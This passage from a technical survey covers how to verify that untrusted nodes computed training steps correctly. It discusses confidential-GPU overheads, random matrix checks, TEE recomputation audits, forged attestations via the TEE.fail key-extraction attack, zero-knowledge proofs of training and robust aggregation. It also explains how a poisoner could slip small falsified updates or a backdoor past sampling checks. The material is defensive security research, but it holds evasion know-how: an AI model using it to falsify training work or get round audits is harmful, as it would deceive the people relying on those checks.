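In published figures, training on several GPUs in confidential mode takes from about 1.1 times to more than 40 times as long as training without it. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the high figures, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports the low ones.

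| Study | Model | GPUs | Time per step, relative to unprotected training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | average of six models | 4 | 8.68 times |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-2-XL, default settings | 4 | 41.6 times |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-2-XL, after tuning | 4 | 3.03 times |
| Asad and Grunseid | 41 billion parameters, BF16 | 8 | 1.13 times |
| Asad and Grunseid | 43 billion parameters, mixture of experts | 8 | 1.11 times |
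| Asad and Grunseid | 41 billion parameters, 8-bit format | 8 | 1.24 times |

Lee and colleagues could not measure confidential training on several GPUs because NVIDIA had not released the drivers for it. Instead, they wrote their own encryption routines to run on the GPUs and added them to ordinary training. On a single H100, their version came within 16% of the real confidential mode for image classifiers, and within 1.3% on average for language models. But a comparison on one GPU could not test the traffic between GPUs, which causes most of the slowdown.

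Asad and Grunseid ran the same training twice on one server with eight B200 GPUs, once with the protection on and once with it off. NVIDIA's system encrypted the links. With BF16, the protection increased the dense model's time per step from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds, and they put the overall overhead of BF16 training at 10 to 13%. They work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company, which has an interest in a low figure. They also used models developed in-house, so outsiders would find it hard to repeat the test exactly.

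Most of the gap comes from how often the GPUs have to encrypt data and how fast they can do it. In data-parallel training, GPUs usually average their gradients by passing pieces around a ring. With n GPUs, this takes 2·(n − 1) rounds, and in each round a GPU encrypts what it sends and decrypts what it receives, for a total of 4·(n − 1) operations per GPU, or 12 with four GPUs. The training software splits the gradient into blocks and sends each one as soon as it is ready. GPT-2-XL needed 142 of these exchanges in each training step, or 1,704 encryptions and decryptions per GPU. ResNet-50, a small image classifier, needed five exchanges and 60 operations.

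GPT-2-XL also did little computation relative to the encryption work, because it left room in memory for only one training example per GPU. Larger blocks reduced the number of exchanges to nine. Each exchange took only 1.6 times as much work to encrypt, so the total encryption work fell by about 90%, which cut the slowdown from 41.6-fold to 3.03-fold.

On the B200s, encryption reduced the speed of the links between GPUs by only 10 to 18%. This slows only the part of each training step that the GPUs spend exchanging data, and the calculations run at almost full speed. The 2026 figures are therefore the better guide to training on a single new server, despite the company's interest in them. The 2025 study is more useful as a warning about software that sends many small encrypted messages.

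Neither study measured training across several servers. Asad and Grunseid explain that a GPU in confidential mode cannot send data straight to the network. The data have to pass through the main processor over an encrypted connection that carries about 10 gigabytes per second. At that speed, a 17-gigabyte gradient for a model with 8.6 billion parameters takes 1.7 seconds to leave the GPU. That delay matters little if each training step takes a minute, but it would noticeably slow a cluster that takes a few seconds per step.

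If each node in the running example were a server like the one with eight B200s, an overhead of 10 to 13% would equal 100,000 to 130,000 extra tasks. Replaying 3% of the tasks adds only 30,000 but leaves the other 97% unchecked. Giving every task to a second node adds 1,000,000. For a coordinator worried about a poisoner who falsifies only a few tasks, attestation is worth the overhead, provided the nodes have the right hardware and their owners cannot tamper with it.

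### Checking an untrusted GPU

Many nodes do not have the right hardware. Consumer cards such as the RTX 4090 have no confidential mode, and neither does the A100, which is still common in data centres. CPUs with TEEs are more widespread but much slower at training. A mixed design lets an ordinary GPU do most of the computation while a TEE on the CPU checks it.

One way to do this is to check the matrix products, which take up most of the computing time. The test, named after the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds, who published it in the 1970s, is the random-weight version of the checksums used to detect faulty chips. Suppose the GPU multiplies A, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by B, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the GPU returns (21, 20) and (41, 52). Plain checksums would miss the error because every row and column still has the right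 sum.

After the GPU has answered, the TEE draws a list of random weights, r, such as (1, 2). It then calculates the same quantity in two ways:

- B·r = (5·1 + 6·2, 7·1 + 8·2) = (17, 23), and multiplying A by this gives (63, 143).
- The GPU's product times r is (21·1 + 20·2, 41·1 + 52·2) = (61, 145).

The two results differ, so the GPU's answer is wrong. The correct product would have given (63, 143).

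This false answer passes only if the two weights are equal. If the TEE draws each weight from 1,000 possible values, the answer has a one in 1,000 chance of passing, and no other false answer is more likely to pass. Repeating the test once with new weights reduces the chance to one in a million. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, one test takes about 1/1,400 as much arithmetic as the multiplication.

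Slalom, an early system of this kind, used the test to check computations by models that had already been trained. It converted the numbers to integers so that rounding would not affect the test. Training is harder to check this way because it normally uses floating-point numbers, so the TEE has to allow for small rounding differences. The GPU must also send the TEE the result of every product in the forward and backward passes, and the TEE must do all the calculations between the products itself.

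### Recomputing hidden steps

In *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) avoid most of that traffic by having the TEE recompute randomly chosen training steps in full. They designed the system for companies that promise to train with *differential privacy*, a method that limits how much a model can reveal about any one person. The training program limits each example's gradient to a maximum length C, averages the gradients and adds random noise. The noise makes the model less accurate, so a company has a reason to leave it out. A regulator without access to the private data cannot replay the training, but a TEE on the company's own server can.

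Each training step goes as follows:

1. The GPU calculates and shortens the gradients, averages them and sends the average to the TEE.
2. The TEE rejects any average longer than C, since gradients of length C or less cannot have a longer average.
3. The TEE decides at random, with a probability of 10%, whether to recompute the step. As in other audits by replay, it decides only after the GPU has submitted its result.
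4. The TEE generates the noise and updates its own copy of the model. It then sends the GPU the random seed for the noise, so that the GPU can make the same update without receiving the whole model.

The recomputation runs in the background while training continues. The TEE certifies the finished model only when every check has passed.

If the TEE has a 10% chance of checking each step, it catches a company that falsifies 50 steps 99.5% of the time. On language models, checking this way took 4.4% to 14.9% longer than private training on the GPU alone. Ge and colleagues estimated from a few steps that training entirely inside the processor's TEE would have taken 8.0 to 9.2 times as long.

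The first pair of figures is so low because the checks can just keep up with training. Recomputing a tenth of the steps at about a ninth of the GPU's speed takes the processor slightly less time than the GPU needs for the whole run. When the researchers raised the share of steps checked to 15%, the checks fell behind on the larger models, and the overhead rose to as much as 30.2%. The tests used 64 virtual processors to check one GPU, and they fine-tuned fairly small models. If the GPU were 100 times as fast as the processor, the same method could check only about 1% of the steps without slowing training.

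The TEE has to tolerate differences in rounding, and a cheating node could exploit that tolerance at every step. The TEE therefore adds up the differences it finds and stops the training when the total exceeds a fixed limit. Honest rounding adds little to the total, but a node that stays just within the tolerance at each step soon exceeds the limit. When a difference is unusually large, the TEE repeats the calculation in FP64 to check whether rounding could explain it, and it accepts only a limited number of such cases.

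Ge and colleagues express the result as a limit on the total change a cheat can hide over a whole run, which a fixed tolerance would not provide. For GPT-2 models, a cheat has at most a 5% chance of hiding within-tolerance changes that total more than 9.5 times C. Their tests suggest that changes of that size would steer the model about as far as nine or ten completely false steps.

A company that falsifies only one step still escapes detection 90% of the time, but Ge and colleagues argue that it would gain little. They tried three ways of steering the private model towards one trained without noise, and 50 false steps improved the score by less than one percentage point on all but one task, where the gain was about 2.3 points. They do not claim that every attack would be so weak, and their experiments did not test poisoning meant to plant a hidden behaviour. Their worst-case calculation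 shows that a few false steps aimed at one person could weaken that person's privacy protection by a factor of hundreds.

A company that fails a check might also start again. If it falsifies 20 steps, it has a 12% chance of escaping detection, so it would succeed after about eight attempts on average. The TEE can prevent this by recording the failure and refusing to certify later runs, but only if the machine has storage that the owner cannot reset.

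### Forged attestations

An owner who can extract the signing key from a machine can produce a valid attestation for software that never ran there. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that makes this possible. SecurityWeek reported that the attack requires physical access to the machine and can extract secret keys from both Intel's and AMD's TEEs. The attacker can also use stolen attestation keys to defeat NVIDIA's GPU protection and run AI workloads that appear to be protected but use no TEE. According to Rezabek and colleagues, the equipment costs less than $1,000.

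Neither Intel nor AMD promised a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations, for the same reason. Both companies designed their TEEs mainly to protect customers from the software on a rented server, and assumed that whoever housed the server would not tamper with the hardware. AMD has made one small change to this approach, according to Asad and colleagues. Its current firmware checks for a related kind of tampering at start-up and includes the result in the attestation.

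The assumption is reasonable for a large cloud provider, which would lose far more from a scandal than it could gain by attacking a customer. It is much weaker when strangers host the nodes, because the people with a reason to cheat then also control the machines. In the running example, a dishonest owner with a stolen key could sign any gradient, and a coordinator that relied on attestation alone would accept all 10,000 of that node's results. The coordinator could reduce this risk by replaying 100 tasks from each attested node, which is 1% extra work. It would almost certainly catch a node that fakes everything and would have about a 63% chance of catching one that fakes one task in 100, but it would usually miss a poisoner who falsifies a single task.

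### Vouching for the machine

Ordinary attestation shows what a machine is running but not where it is. Several proposals add evidence that the machine is in a guarded building, where an attacker is unlikely to reach it.

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek and colleagues) adds a second signature, from a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) that the cloud provider certifies. The main difficulty is that an attacker could combine an attestation from a machine at home with a TPM signature from an honest machine in a data centre. To detect this, the checker compares the start-up measurements that both signatures cover. When customers rent a whole server and install their own host software, the processor's attestation also includes a hash of the key that makes the second signature, which ties both signatures to the same machine. When the cloud provider runs the host software, the link is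 weaker and depends on the provider operating its systems properly.

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a simpler method that needs no TPM. The organisation that manages a machine signs a certificate containing the unique identifier of its processor. The checker verifies the attestation as usual, then confirms that the same identifier appears in the certificate. A key stolen from another machine does not help an attacker, because the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to the wrong processor. The organisation can withdraw its certificate when it sells a machine. The extra check takes about five milliseconds, whereas getting a TPM signature takes 300 to 550 milliseconds.

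Intel offers a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD lets registered cloud providers use signing keys that identify the provider. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, keeps a shared register of processors and their locations. Sakurai notes that adding a machine to the register requires a majority vote and costly evidence, such as a visit by members. This is slower than having one organisation issue certificates, but users don't have to trust a single organisation.

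These schemes make attestation more convincing for a hospital that rents servers from a well-known provider, because they identify who is responsible for the machine's physical security. They offer little to an open training run on home computers, because the owners have no independent party to vouch for them. Rival states have a similar problem, because the state that houses the machines is the one being checked.

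## Cryptographic proofs that a training step was computed correctly

Unlike attestation, which fails if the machine's owner can extract its signing key, a cryptographic proof doesn't depend on the hardware. After carrying out a training step, the node runs a much longer calculation that produces a short file, the proof. Anyone can check the file with a public program, and a node that got the step wrong has practically no chance of producing a file that passes. A *zero-knowledge proof* also reveals nothing about the node's data or weights beyond the step's correctness, so it suits hospitals with private records as well as strangers on the internet. The obstacle is that proving a training step for a language model currently takes roughly a thousand times as long as the step itself.

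### Turning a step into equations

Proof systems work with whole numbers, so the node first converts its weights and activations to fixed point by multiplying them by a set scale and rounding. With a scale of 100, 3.16 becomes 316. Multiplying two scaled numbers applies the scale twice, so the node divides each product by 100.

In the one-weight example, the weight is 3, the input 2, the label 10 and the learning rate 0.01. In fixed point these become 300, 200, 1,000 and 1, and the training step becomes four equations:

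- Prediction: 300·200/100 = 600
- Error: 600 − 1,000 = −400
- Gradient: 2·(−400)·200/100 = −1,600
- New weight: 300 − 1·(−1,600)/100 = 316

The node has to convince the checker that it knows numbers that satisfy all four equations, without revealing those numbers, which cryptographers call the *witness*.

The calculation uses a *finite field*, where whole numbers wrap around at a fixed prime, like hours on a clock. If the prime is 101, then 60 + 50 = 9. *VeriLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a prime with about 77 digits. It proves that LoRA fine-tuning, which leaves the model's original weights unchanged, was computed correctly.

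Arithmetic in a finite field is exact, so honest nodes with different GPUs get the same result. But the proof covers the fixed-point calculation, not the floating-point one that GPUs normally run. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, trained with the fixed-point version and found that perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by 2.2 to 3.0%. Their proof also allows a small approximation error in each number, so a poisoner could again make small changes without being detected.

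The node commits to its weights and data before the proof begins. A plain hash would prevent the node from changing them undetected, but the checker will later need the value of a linear combination of all the weights. A *polynomial commitment* lets the node reveal that one value and prove that it was computed from the committed weights.

### Checking a sum without adding it up

The *sumcheck* protocol confirms the long sums in a matrix product without making the checker add them up. Suppose the node claims that

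1·5 + 2·6 + 3·7 + 4·8 = 70

The node labels the four terms with two binary digits, x and y, as 00, 01, 10 and 11. The first factors are then given by 1 + 2x + y, and the second factors by 5 + 2x + y. Both formulas can also be evaluated at other points, such as x = 3, and the protocol uses those values.

1. The node adds the terms for y = 0 and y = 1 but leaves x open. This gives a polynomial, 17 + 28x + 8x², which it sends to the checker. The polynomial is 17 at x = 0 and 53 at x = 1, and the checker confirms that these add up to 70.
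2. The checker picks a random value for x, say 3. The polynomial gives 173 there, so the node now has to show that the two products at x = 3 add up to 173.
3. The node sends a polynomial for those two products, 77 + 18y + y². It is 77 at y = 0 and 96 at y = 1, which add up to 173.
4. The checker picks a random value for y, say 2, where the polynomial gives 117. It asks the node to open its commitments at x = 3 and y = 2. The node reveals 9 and 13, and 9·13 = 117, so the checker accepts.

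Suppose the node claims 71 instead. The true polynomial would show that this total is wrong, so the node has to send a false one, such as 17 + 29x + 8x². At x = 3 this gives 176 instead of 173, so the node must now support another false claim. It has to keep sending false polynomials until the last step, where the checker catches the error using the committed numbers. The node avoids detection only if the checker happens to pick a point where a false polynomial agrees with the true one. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at no more than two points, and the checker has about 2²⁵⁴ to choose from.

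Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds. Liao and colleagues' method checks the whole product of two matrices, each with 4,096 rows and columns, in 36 rounds. A single false entry among the product's 17 million makes the proof fail. Their version also hides the polynomials, which would otherwise reveal something about the data.

The checker doesn't have to be online, because the node can derive each random number from a hash of everything it has sent so far. It gets the number only after committing to its message. Retrying until a favorable number comes up, as a node might do to rig an audit, would be impractical because each attempt has almost no chance of success.

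### Looking up the other functions

Exponentials and similar functions are hard to express as a few additions and multiplications, so the parties agree on a table of inputs and outputs, and the node proves that every pair it used is in the table.

Suppose the table contains the exponential function rounded to whole numbers, with e¹ = 3, e² = 7 and e³ = 20, stored as 103, 207 and 320. A node that needed e² twice and e³ once has used 207, 207 and 320. It commits to this list and to the number of times each table entry occurs, which is 0, 2 and 1. The checker then picks a random number β, and the node proves that

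1/(β+207) + 1/(β+207) + 1/(β+320) = 0/(β+103) + 2/(β+207) + 1/(β+320)

Both sides are sums, so the node can use sumcheck again. If it had used 8 for e², the left side would contain 1/(β+208), and no counts could make the two sides equal except at a few values of β. Liao and colleagues' tables have 65,536 entries, so larger numbers have to be split into pieces. Each input to the softmax function in the attention layers is split into five.

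### From one operation to a whole run

The proof of a full step starts at the result and works backwards. Each check ends with a claim about the operation's inputs, which are the outputs of the previous operation. This continues until the only remaining claims are about the committed weights and data. The finished proof links the commitments to the weights before and after the step.

*Folding* combines the 10,000 proofs from a run of 10,000 steps into one, so the checker doesn't have to go through them all. Checking a proof is itself a computation, so the node can prove that it has checked two proofs and that the second starts from the weights the first ended with. It merges the proofs in pairs, then merges the results, and after 14 rounds a single proof covers the run.

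Akgül and colleagues folded 10,000 training-step proofs together in 8.7 minutes on four GPUs. The result was 2.6 megabytes and took 132 milliseconds to check. Without folding, the proofs would have totaled 2.2 gigabytes and taken 76 seconds to check.

### How long a proof takes

Kaizen, the first system in the table below, proves complete training steps for an image classifier on batches of 16 images (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024, *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*). An early version took 22 minutes per step, and *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of about 15 minutes. *SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) proves complete steps for a recurrent network, an older kind of text model.

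The two systems for language models cover only LoRA. Akgül and colleagues used a server with two to four 80-gigabyte GPUs, while Liao and colleagues used a single 80-gigabyte A100. The last column shows how long a node would need to prove 10,000 such steps one after another.

| System | Model and type of training | Proving time per step | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen (Abbaszadeh and colleagues) | VGG-11, 10 million parameters, all trained | about 15 minutes | 104 days |
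| SUMMER (Li and Fan) | recurrent network, 12 million parameters, all trained | 70 seconds | 8 days |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning (Akgül and colleagues) | unnamed language model, LoRA | 17 to 31 seconds | 2 to 4 days |
| VeriLoRA (Liao and colleagues) | language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, LoRA | 122 to 249 seconds | 14 to 29 days |

Akgül and colleagues report the shortest times, but these are hard to interpret without knowing the size of the model. Liao and colleagues name their models, but each step processed only one training example. Their system also takes 156 to 554 seconds at the start to commit to the model's weights.

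Estimates of the slowdown vary widely. Liao and colleagues put it at about three orders of magnitude, but their times for the smallest model (122 seconds for the proof and 0.89 seconds for the plain step) give a factor of about 140. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports factors of 5,000 to 11,000 for the same software on a model with seven billion parameters.

The higher estimate can't be right for a complete step. It implies that an A100 can train on 2,048 tokens in 23 milliseconds, but the arithmetic alone would take about 180 milliseconds at the chip's top speed. The proof took 253 seconds, about 1,400 times that minimum. A thousand is therefore a reasonable round figure for the slowdown relative to efficient training.

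Checking a proof can also take longer than redoing the step. For the smallest model, Liao and colleagues needed 1.87 seconds to check the proof, about twice as long as running the step without a proof. Xia, Xu and Wang measured 12 to 47 seconds for the larger models. A coordinator that has the data and a suitable GPU would do better to replay the step. Proofs are useful when the data or weights are private, or when many people with ordinary computers want to check the same run.

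### Why proving is slow

Xia, Xu and Wang identify four causes:

1. **Large numbers.** GPUs are built to multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. Many proof systems use 256-bit numbers, and one multiplication of these takes many smaller ones. Until recently, proof software didn't use the GPU's tensor cores at all.
2. **Intermediate values.** The witness includes every activation, table lookup and gradient. Proving one LoRA step for a model with seven billion parameters takes 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and it fits on one GPU only because the software processes the layers one at a time.
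3. **Commitments.** The node has to encode and commit to all these values. With one common method, committing to 268 million numbers and proving a value took 463 seconds on a server's main processor.
4. **Memory limits.** A LoRA step for a model with 13 billion parameters needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte GPU has, though it ran on one with 80 gigabytes.

Longer inputs take less time per token to prove because some of the work doesn't grow with input length. When Xia, Xu and Wang increased the input from 64 to 2,048 tokens, the time to open the commitments to the weights stayed at about 11.5 seconds. The time for the whole proof rose from 38 to 253 seconds, so the time per token fell by almost 80%.

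Proof generation has no single bottleneck. Xia, Xu and Wang cite a GPU system that made sumcheck about eight times as fast but made the whole proof at most 1.64 times as fast. They also made four improvements to zkLLM, a system for proving inference, but proving time fell only from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds because some of the changes slowed other parts down.

### The cost in the running example

If proving a task took a thousand times as much computation as the training itself, the nodes in the running example would have to do the equivalent of a billion extra tasks to prove all million. A node would need almost 17 hours to prove a one-minute step and 19 years to prove a week's work.

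In return, the coordinator would find every false result, even if a poisoner submitted only one. But the first proof would arrive only after training had moved on by 1,000 steps.

The nodes could instead commit to all their tasks and prove only a random sample. Proving 300 tasks per node would be as likely to expose cheating as replaying 300, but the proofs would take 30 times as much computation as the training, whereas the replays would add only 3%.

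A single proof per node is more realistic, and in theory it is enough to deter free-riders if the coordinator pays at the end of the run. The proofs would add 10% to the computation, which at 10 cents per task would cost each node $100, half of its $200 profit. That cost might be acceptable when the data are private and replay is impossible, but a single proof per node would do almost nothing against a poisoner who falsifies a few tasks.

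Like other execution checks, these proofs don't detect falsified labels. Proving a much simpler claim, such as that a private update is small, takes far less work.

### How far proofs of inference have come

Proving that a model produced a given text has become much faster. In November 2026, Anthropic and its partners released FlashProve, a prototype they tested on the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second on one H100. Proving takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as generating the text. Checking a proof for 1,024 tokens takes 17 to 21 seconds on an ordinary processor.

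Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens from the same model. At FlashProve's speed, 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds.

Training is harder to prove than inference, mainly because the weights change. FlashProve takes 39 minutes to commit to a model's weights, but that commitment covers about 16 million requests. If training changed all the weights at every step, the node would need a new commitment each time. Making 10,000 commitments at 39 minutes each would take nine months, not counting the proofs themselves. LoRA avoids most of this work because it keeps the original weights fixed.

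Training also includes a backward pass, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. It also needs higher numerical precision. FlashProve ran a version of the model with weights compressed to four bits, whereas Akgül and colleagues kept 14 bits after the binary point for fine-tuning and expect that larger models may need 20.

FlashProve isn't yet suitable even for training runs in which nodes only generate text. It handles at most 1,024 tokens. It also requires the model to choose its words deterministically, but in reinforcement learning a model usually samples them at random so that it can try different answers to the same problem.

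The software can be wrong even when the mathematics is right. In the version of zkLLM that Xia, Xu and Wang modified, a proof still passed after they changed the weights, because the code didn't connect the weights to the claim. FlashProve has a second, slower checking program written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematical proofs. Help Net Security notes that people still have to confirm that the Lean version, the paper and the fast program all describe the same system.

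### Proving the result instead of the steps

A trainer could avoid most of this work by proving a property of the finished model instead. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) shows how to prove that a model is close to the best possible one for its data. The method applies to *convex* problems, in which training can't get stuck at a minimum of the loss that isn't the lowest.

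The one-weight example is such a problem. The average gradient for nodes A and B is 5w − 24, which is zero at the best weight, 4.8. Suppose a trainer returns 4.82 and proves that the gradient there is 0.1. The gradient changes by 5 for each unit of w, so the weight must be within 0.1/5 = 0.02 of the best one. The trainer can show this by proving a single gradient computation over all the data, however many steps the training took.

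Tan and colleagues also chose this approach for security, because a trainer who picks the random seed can influence the model while carrying out every step correctly. For example, it could train with many seeds and keep the model that best suits its purpose. A proof of the steps would still pass, but a proof that the model is near the optimum limits how much the choice of seed can change the model. The method doesn't apply to neural networks because their training objectives are not convex, but the coordinator can limit the problem there by assigning the seeds itself.

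Liang and colleagues' method lets a trainer prove how well a language model performs. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the loss on new text. The auditor chooses the test text after the trainer has committed to the finished weights, so the trainer cannot tune the model to it. The trainer then runs the model on the text and proves the score. The same method can compare the model with an earlier version or measure how differently it treats two groups of people.

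Proving the main operations for 512 tokens took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times leave out some parts of a complete audit, but the work doesn't grow with the length of training. With VeriLoRA, proving 10,000 LoRA steps for a 13-billion-parameter model would take about a month.

A good score may be all that a customer wants, but a proof of the score doesn't cover most of what the other checks try to establish, such as which data the trainer used, how much computing power the training took, or whether the trainer copied the model from someone else. In the running example, it wouldn't show which of the 100 nodes had done their work. It also wouldn't reveal a backdoor unless the auditor's text happened to contain the trigger, so anyone worried about poisoning still needs a check of the steps.

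### A proposal for the largest training runs

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose to make proofs affordable by proving only small samples of the original floating-point computation. They have not built the system, which would work as follows:

1. Before training, the trainer commits to the data, the starting weights and a full description of the training step.
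2. At every step, the GPUs commit to six sets of intermediate values per layer. A device that the auditor controls hashes the traffic between the machines, so the trainer can't later invent a different run.
3. The auditor picks a step, a set of values and some random entries.
4. The trainer repeats the step from its stored weights and proves that the chosen entries are correct and match the commitments and the recorded traffic.

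The auditor doesn't learn the data or the model's design. The proofs can also carry a running total of the computation used and fail if it exceeds a declared limit, which would be useful for an agreement between states.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* had earlier put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs at a factor of about 500,000. Most of the 2 to 10% comes from making the GPUs deterministic, which added 1.6 to 8.2% in tests on a model with seven billion parameters. The total may be too low, because a similar fine-tuning system cited by Xia, Xu and Wang added 11 to 36% to training time. That system also records intermediate values and later checks samples, but it uses trusted hardware instead of proofs.

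Sampling entries is also a weaker check than sumcheck. If the auditor tests 4,605 random entries, a change to 1% of them has about one chance in 10²⁰ of going undetected. But a change to one entry in 10,000 goes undetected 63% of the time, even when the auditor picks the right step and the right set of values. Sumcheck would detect a single false entry, but it needs exact arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues hope a version of sumcheck for approximate calculations can solve this problem.

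That is one of 13 open problems listed in the proposal, which describes proving the backward pass as the riskiest and states that nobody has done it for a model with a million parameters or more. Kaizen has done it for a model with ten million parameters in fixed-point arithmetic, so floating-point arithmetic remains unsolved. Another problem is making the backward pass of attention deterministic with less than 5% overhead. This may be closer to a solution than the proposal suggests, since DeepSeek reports deterministic training kernels with minimal overhead.

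The auditor also needs a reliable way to match network traffic to the numbers in the training step, and still can't see traffic between GPUs inside one machine. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token and include many of the largest current models.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a working prototype could be ready in about three years if research on these problems goes well. Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design for rival states that relies on recomputation in a sealed environment. It keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a tentative fallback in case they mature.

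## Combining updates so that a minority cannot steer the model

Robust aggregation limits the damage a false update can do by combining the updates with a rule that keeps a minority of nodes from moving the result very far. A coordinator can use it without seeing the nodes' data or waiting for proofs. It needs no special hardware and little extra computation, but it doesn't establish whether any particular node did its work.

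### Why the average fails

Suppose four honest nodes return 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 as the gradient for one weight, and a fifth node returns a false 50. The four honest values average 1.05. The average of all five is 10.84, so the weight moves about ten times too far. The median of all five, the middle value in sorted order, is 1.1.

The dishonest node can even choose the average. If it guesses that the honest values add up to about 4.2, it can bring the average of the five updates to about −3 by sending 5·(−3) − 4.2 = −19.2. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that no rule based on a linear combination of the updates, such as an average, tolerates even one Byzantine node.

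Now suppose the fifth node returns 0.6. An honest node with unusual examples could return the same number, so it doesn't look suspicious. The average falls to 0.96 and the median to 1.0. Whatever the fifth node returns, the median stays between 1.0 and 1.1, so its error is at most 0.05. A dishonest node can still choose the direction of that error at every step.

### Five rules

A real update contains a number for every weight in the model. Some rules treat each weight separately, while others treat the whole update as a point in space and measure distances or angles between points.

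**Coordinate-wise median.** For each weight, the coordinator sorts the values from all nodes and takes the middle one.

To compute a **trimmed mean**, the coordinator drops the f largest and f smallest values for each weight and averages the rest, where f is the number of dishonest nodes it wants to guard against. With f = 1, dropping 0.9 and 50 leaves an average of 1.1. In the running example, with f = 5, the rule averages 90 of the 100 values, so it discards much less honest work than the median.

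**Krum**, a rule from Blanchard and colleagues, picks the single update closest to its neighbours. For each update, the coordinator adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest others, where n is the number of nodes and f is the number of faulty or malicious nodes the rule is meant to tolerate. It keeps the update with the lowest total. If five nodes send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 50, and f = 1, each total covers the two nearest updates. The updates 1.0 and 1.1 tie for the lowest total, 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, while the total for 50 is about 4,773. A variant, Multi-Krum, averages several of the updates with the lowest totals.

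**Clipping around a running average.** Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proposed starting from the previous step's result, v, and limiting how far each new update xᵢ can pull away from it:

v ← v + (1/n)·Σ (xᵢ − v)·min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖)

Here τ is the largest difference from v that the coordinator counts. With v = 1.0 and τ = 0.3, the false 50 counts as 1.3, and the result is 1.1. One node can move the result by at most τ/n, or 0.06, each time the coordinator applies the formula.

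**Comparison with trusted data.** In *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020), a method for federated learning, the server collects a small clean dataset and computes its own update from it. Each client's update gets a trust score, the cosine of the angle between it and the server's update, with negative scores set to zero. The server then scales the clients' updates to the length of its own and averages them, weighted by their scores.

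Suppose the server's update is (3, 4), which has length 5. Client A sends (4, 3), which gets a score of 0.96. Client B sends (0, 50), which gets a score of 0.8, and the server scales it down to (0, 5). Client C sends (−30, −40), which points the opposite way and gets a score of zero. The average, weighted by score, is about (2.2, 3.9).

*SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares the resource needs and limits of these and other rules. In the table, d is the number of weights.

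| Rule | Coordinator's work grows with | Dishonest nodes tolerated | Out of 100 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | d·n | fewer than half | 49 |
| Trimmed mean | d·n·log n | fewer than half | 49 |
| Krum | d·n² | 2f + 2 < n | 48 |
| Clipping | d·n | fewer than half | 49 |
| FLTrust | d·n, plus its own training | no fixed limit | 60 in tests |

*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) describes a small change to Krum that raises its limit to just under half as well.

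Even Krum takes little computation compared with training. In the running example, it compares 4,950 pairs of updates per step, and each comparison takes about three operations per weight. Training on 2,500 tokens takes a node roughly as much arithmetic as all these comparisons together. If each task covers 2,500 tokens, Krum adds about 1% to the computation, and the other rules add less.

Memory and network traffic are a bigger burden. These rules generally need every node's update separately, so the nodes cannot average their gradients among themselves. For a model with 8.6 billion parameters, the coordinator would receive 1.7 terabytes at every step.

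### How close a rule can get

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, give a precise definition of robustness. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any n updates and any group S containing n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) · Σ_{i∈S} ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖²

where x̄_S is the average of the group. The left side is the squared error of the result if the group S is the honest one. The right side is κ times the variance of that group's updates. The condition has to hold for every possible group because the coordinator doesn't know which nodes are honest. A smaller κ means a better rule, and no finite κ works for the plain average.

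No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f), which is 5/90, or about 0.056, in the running example. Suppose 95 nodes send 0 and five send 1. If the 95 are the honest nodes, the rule has to return 0 because they all agree. But the five that sent 1 may instead be honest, with the dishonest nodes among the 95. The honest average is then 5/95, or about 0.053, and its squared distance from 0, divided by the variance of the honest values, is exactly 5/90.

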